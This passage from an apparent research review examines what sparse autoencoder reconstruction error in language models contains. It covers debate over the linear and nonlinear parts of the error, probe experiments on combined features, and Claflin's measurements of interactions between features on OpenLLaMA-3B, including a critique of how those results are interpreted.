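They consider ordinary missing features less likely, since about a dozen SAEs in a row would have to miss the same features in a very common grammatical task. But those misses aren't independent. The SAEs are trained in similar ways on similar activations, so a weak or dense direction missing from one is likely to be missing from its neighbours. The low scores for predicting the layer 20 error from earlier SAE outputs also suggest this.

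A commenter on the post asked whether the linear or the nonlinear part of the error was responsible. If it was the nonlinear part, the error might merely be keeping activations within the range that later layers can handle, which would be an uninteresting explanation. If it was the linear part, the unfinished features might lie in subspaces with several dimensions but little variance. An SAE would need several latents to learn those and would gain little from doing so.

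Kutsyk replied that the dull explanation was plausible but didn't account for another observation. Replacing a prompt's error with the error from a prompt of the other grammatical number pushes the model towards the other verb form, which suggests that the error carries information about the particular prompt. The commenter agreed that this weakened the dull explanation, but said both explanations could be partly true.

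The swap doesn't show which part matters, because nonlinear error can also carry information about the prompt. For instance, if a "plural" latent falls just below its threshold, the SAE leaves the feature out, and some of the resulting error may be nonlinear. Fitting the linear map at each layer and removing one part at a time would test directly which part matters, but nobody in the exchange had run that experiment. Loss measurements by Engels and colleagues suggest that both parts would have some effect.

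In the same project, Hua tested his suspicion that SAE error holds combinations of features, such as "exactly one of these two is true". Using statements by Alice or Bob about which countries cities are in, he trained linear probes to detect simple properties, such as the speaker and whether the statement was true, and combinations of them. The probes detected the combinations more accurately from the SAE error than from the reconstruction, but the same was true of the simple properties.

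The training method probably explains why probes trained on the error did better than those trained on the full activation. The error vector is only about half as long as the activation vector, and the optimiser seems sensitive to such differences in scale. On other datasets, training with ordinary logistic regression improved all the probes, and those trained on the error no longer did better. The researchers call the results inconclusive.

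### Interactions between features

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) makes the bolder claim that activations encode both which features are present and how they combine. For example, "surprise" means something different with "birthday" than with "diagnosis". On this view, an SAE that can only add directions together leaves that difference in its error.

To test this, Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, using text from Wikipedia, and then predicted its error from the latent strengths $f_i$. The prediction had a linear part, which is a weighted sum of the strengths, and a part for interactions based on

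$$\tfrac12\Big[\Big(\sum_i v_i f_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i (v_i f_i)^2\Big] = \sum_{i<j} v_i v_j f_i f_j .$$

The products on the right are non-zero only when two latents are active together. (The printed formula applies the ½ only to the left-hand square, which would leave some squares of single latents in the result.) The linear and interaction parts together reduced the reconstruction error by 23.4%. The linear part contributed 95.5% of the correction and interactions contributed 4.5%. Claflin accepts that some of the linear part may be features a much larger SAE could learn.

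There is a simpler explanation for most of the linear gain. An SAE's decoder already computes a weighted sum of the latent strengths, so adding another one just changes the decoder:

$$\mathbf{W}_{dec}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{W}\,\mathbf{f} = (\mathbf{W}_{dec}+\mathbf{W})\,\mathbf{f} .$$

If the original decoder had been a least-squares fit for those strengths, the linear part could have improved on it hardly at all. But in this comparison Claflin restricted the SAE to its 250 strongest latents per token, and its error was 0.367, compared with the 0.136 reported for the SAE after training. The linear part was therefore probably adjusting the decoder to work with fewer latents. "Linear" also means something different here, because the inputs are latent strengths and not the activation. The 95.5% therefore can't be used to estimate how large the linear error of Engels and colleagues would be.

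Training everything together gave a larger improvement, reducing reconstruction error by about 41%, from 0.275 to 0.162. If these errors are on the same scale as the earlier 0.136, the original SAE did better than either. Claflin also replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured the KL divergence from its normal output. The table gives the reduction relative to the plain SAE:

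| Part added to the SAE | Trained after the SAE | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Linear only | 29.8% | 50.9% |
| Interactions only | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| Both | 29.8% | 51.9% |

The interactions alone achieve an 8.6% reduction with about 3% of the joint model's parameters, which is efficient. But they add at most about one percentage point once the linear part is present, and Claflin acknowledges that the gains from the two largely overlap.

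Claflin also ran an experiment on the model's behaviour, training a second SAE on the interaction component and choosing the one of its 7,500 latents whose activity differed most among texts that were formal or informal and emotional or neutral. Changing that latent's strength affected the model's preference for four sets of words in a way that the separate effects of formality and emotion didn't explain (p = 0.027). A latent with no such sensitivity had no systematic effect. This is modest evidence of a non-additive effect, from a single latent in one layer of one three-billion-parameter model. Claflin found that the text that activated such latents most strongly was mostly punctuation or words like "that".

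Interactions are nonlinear functions of the latent strengths, so if they matter to SAE error in general, they should appear in its nonlinear part. A clearer test would refit the decoder by least squares for the active latents, add the products of pairs of their strengths, and measure how far the nonlinear FVU falls on new text.
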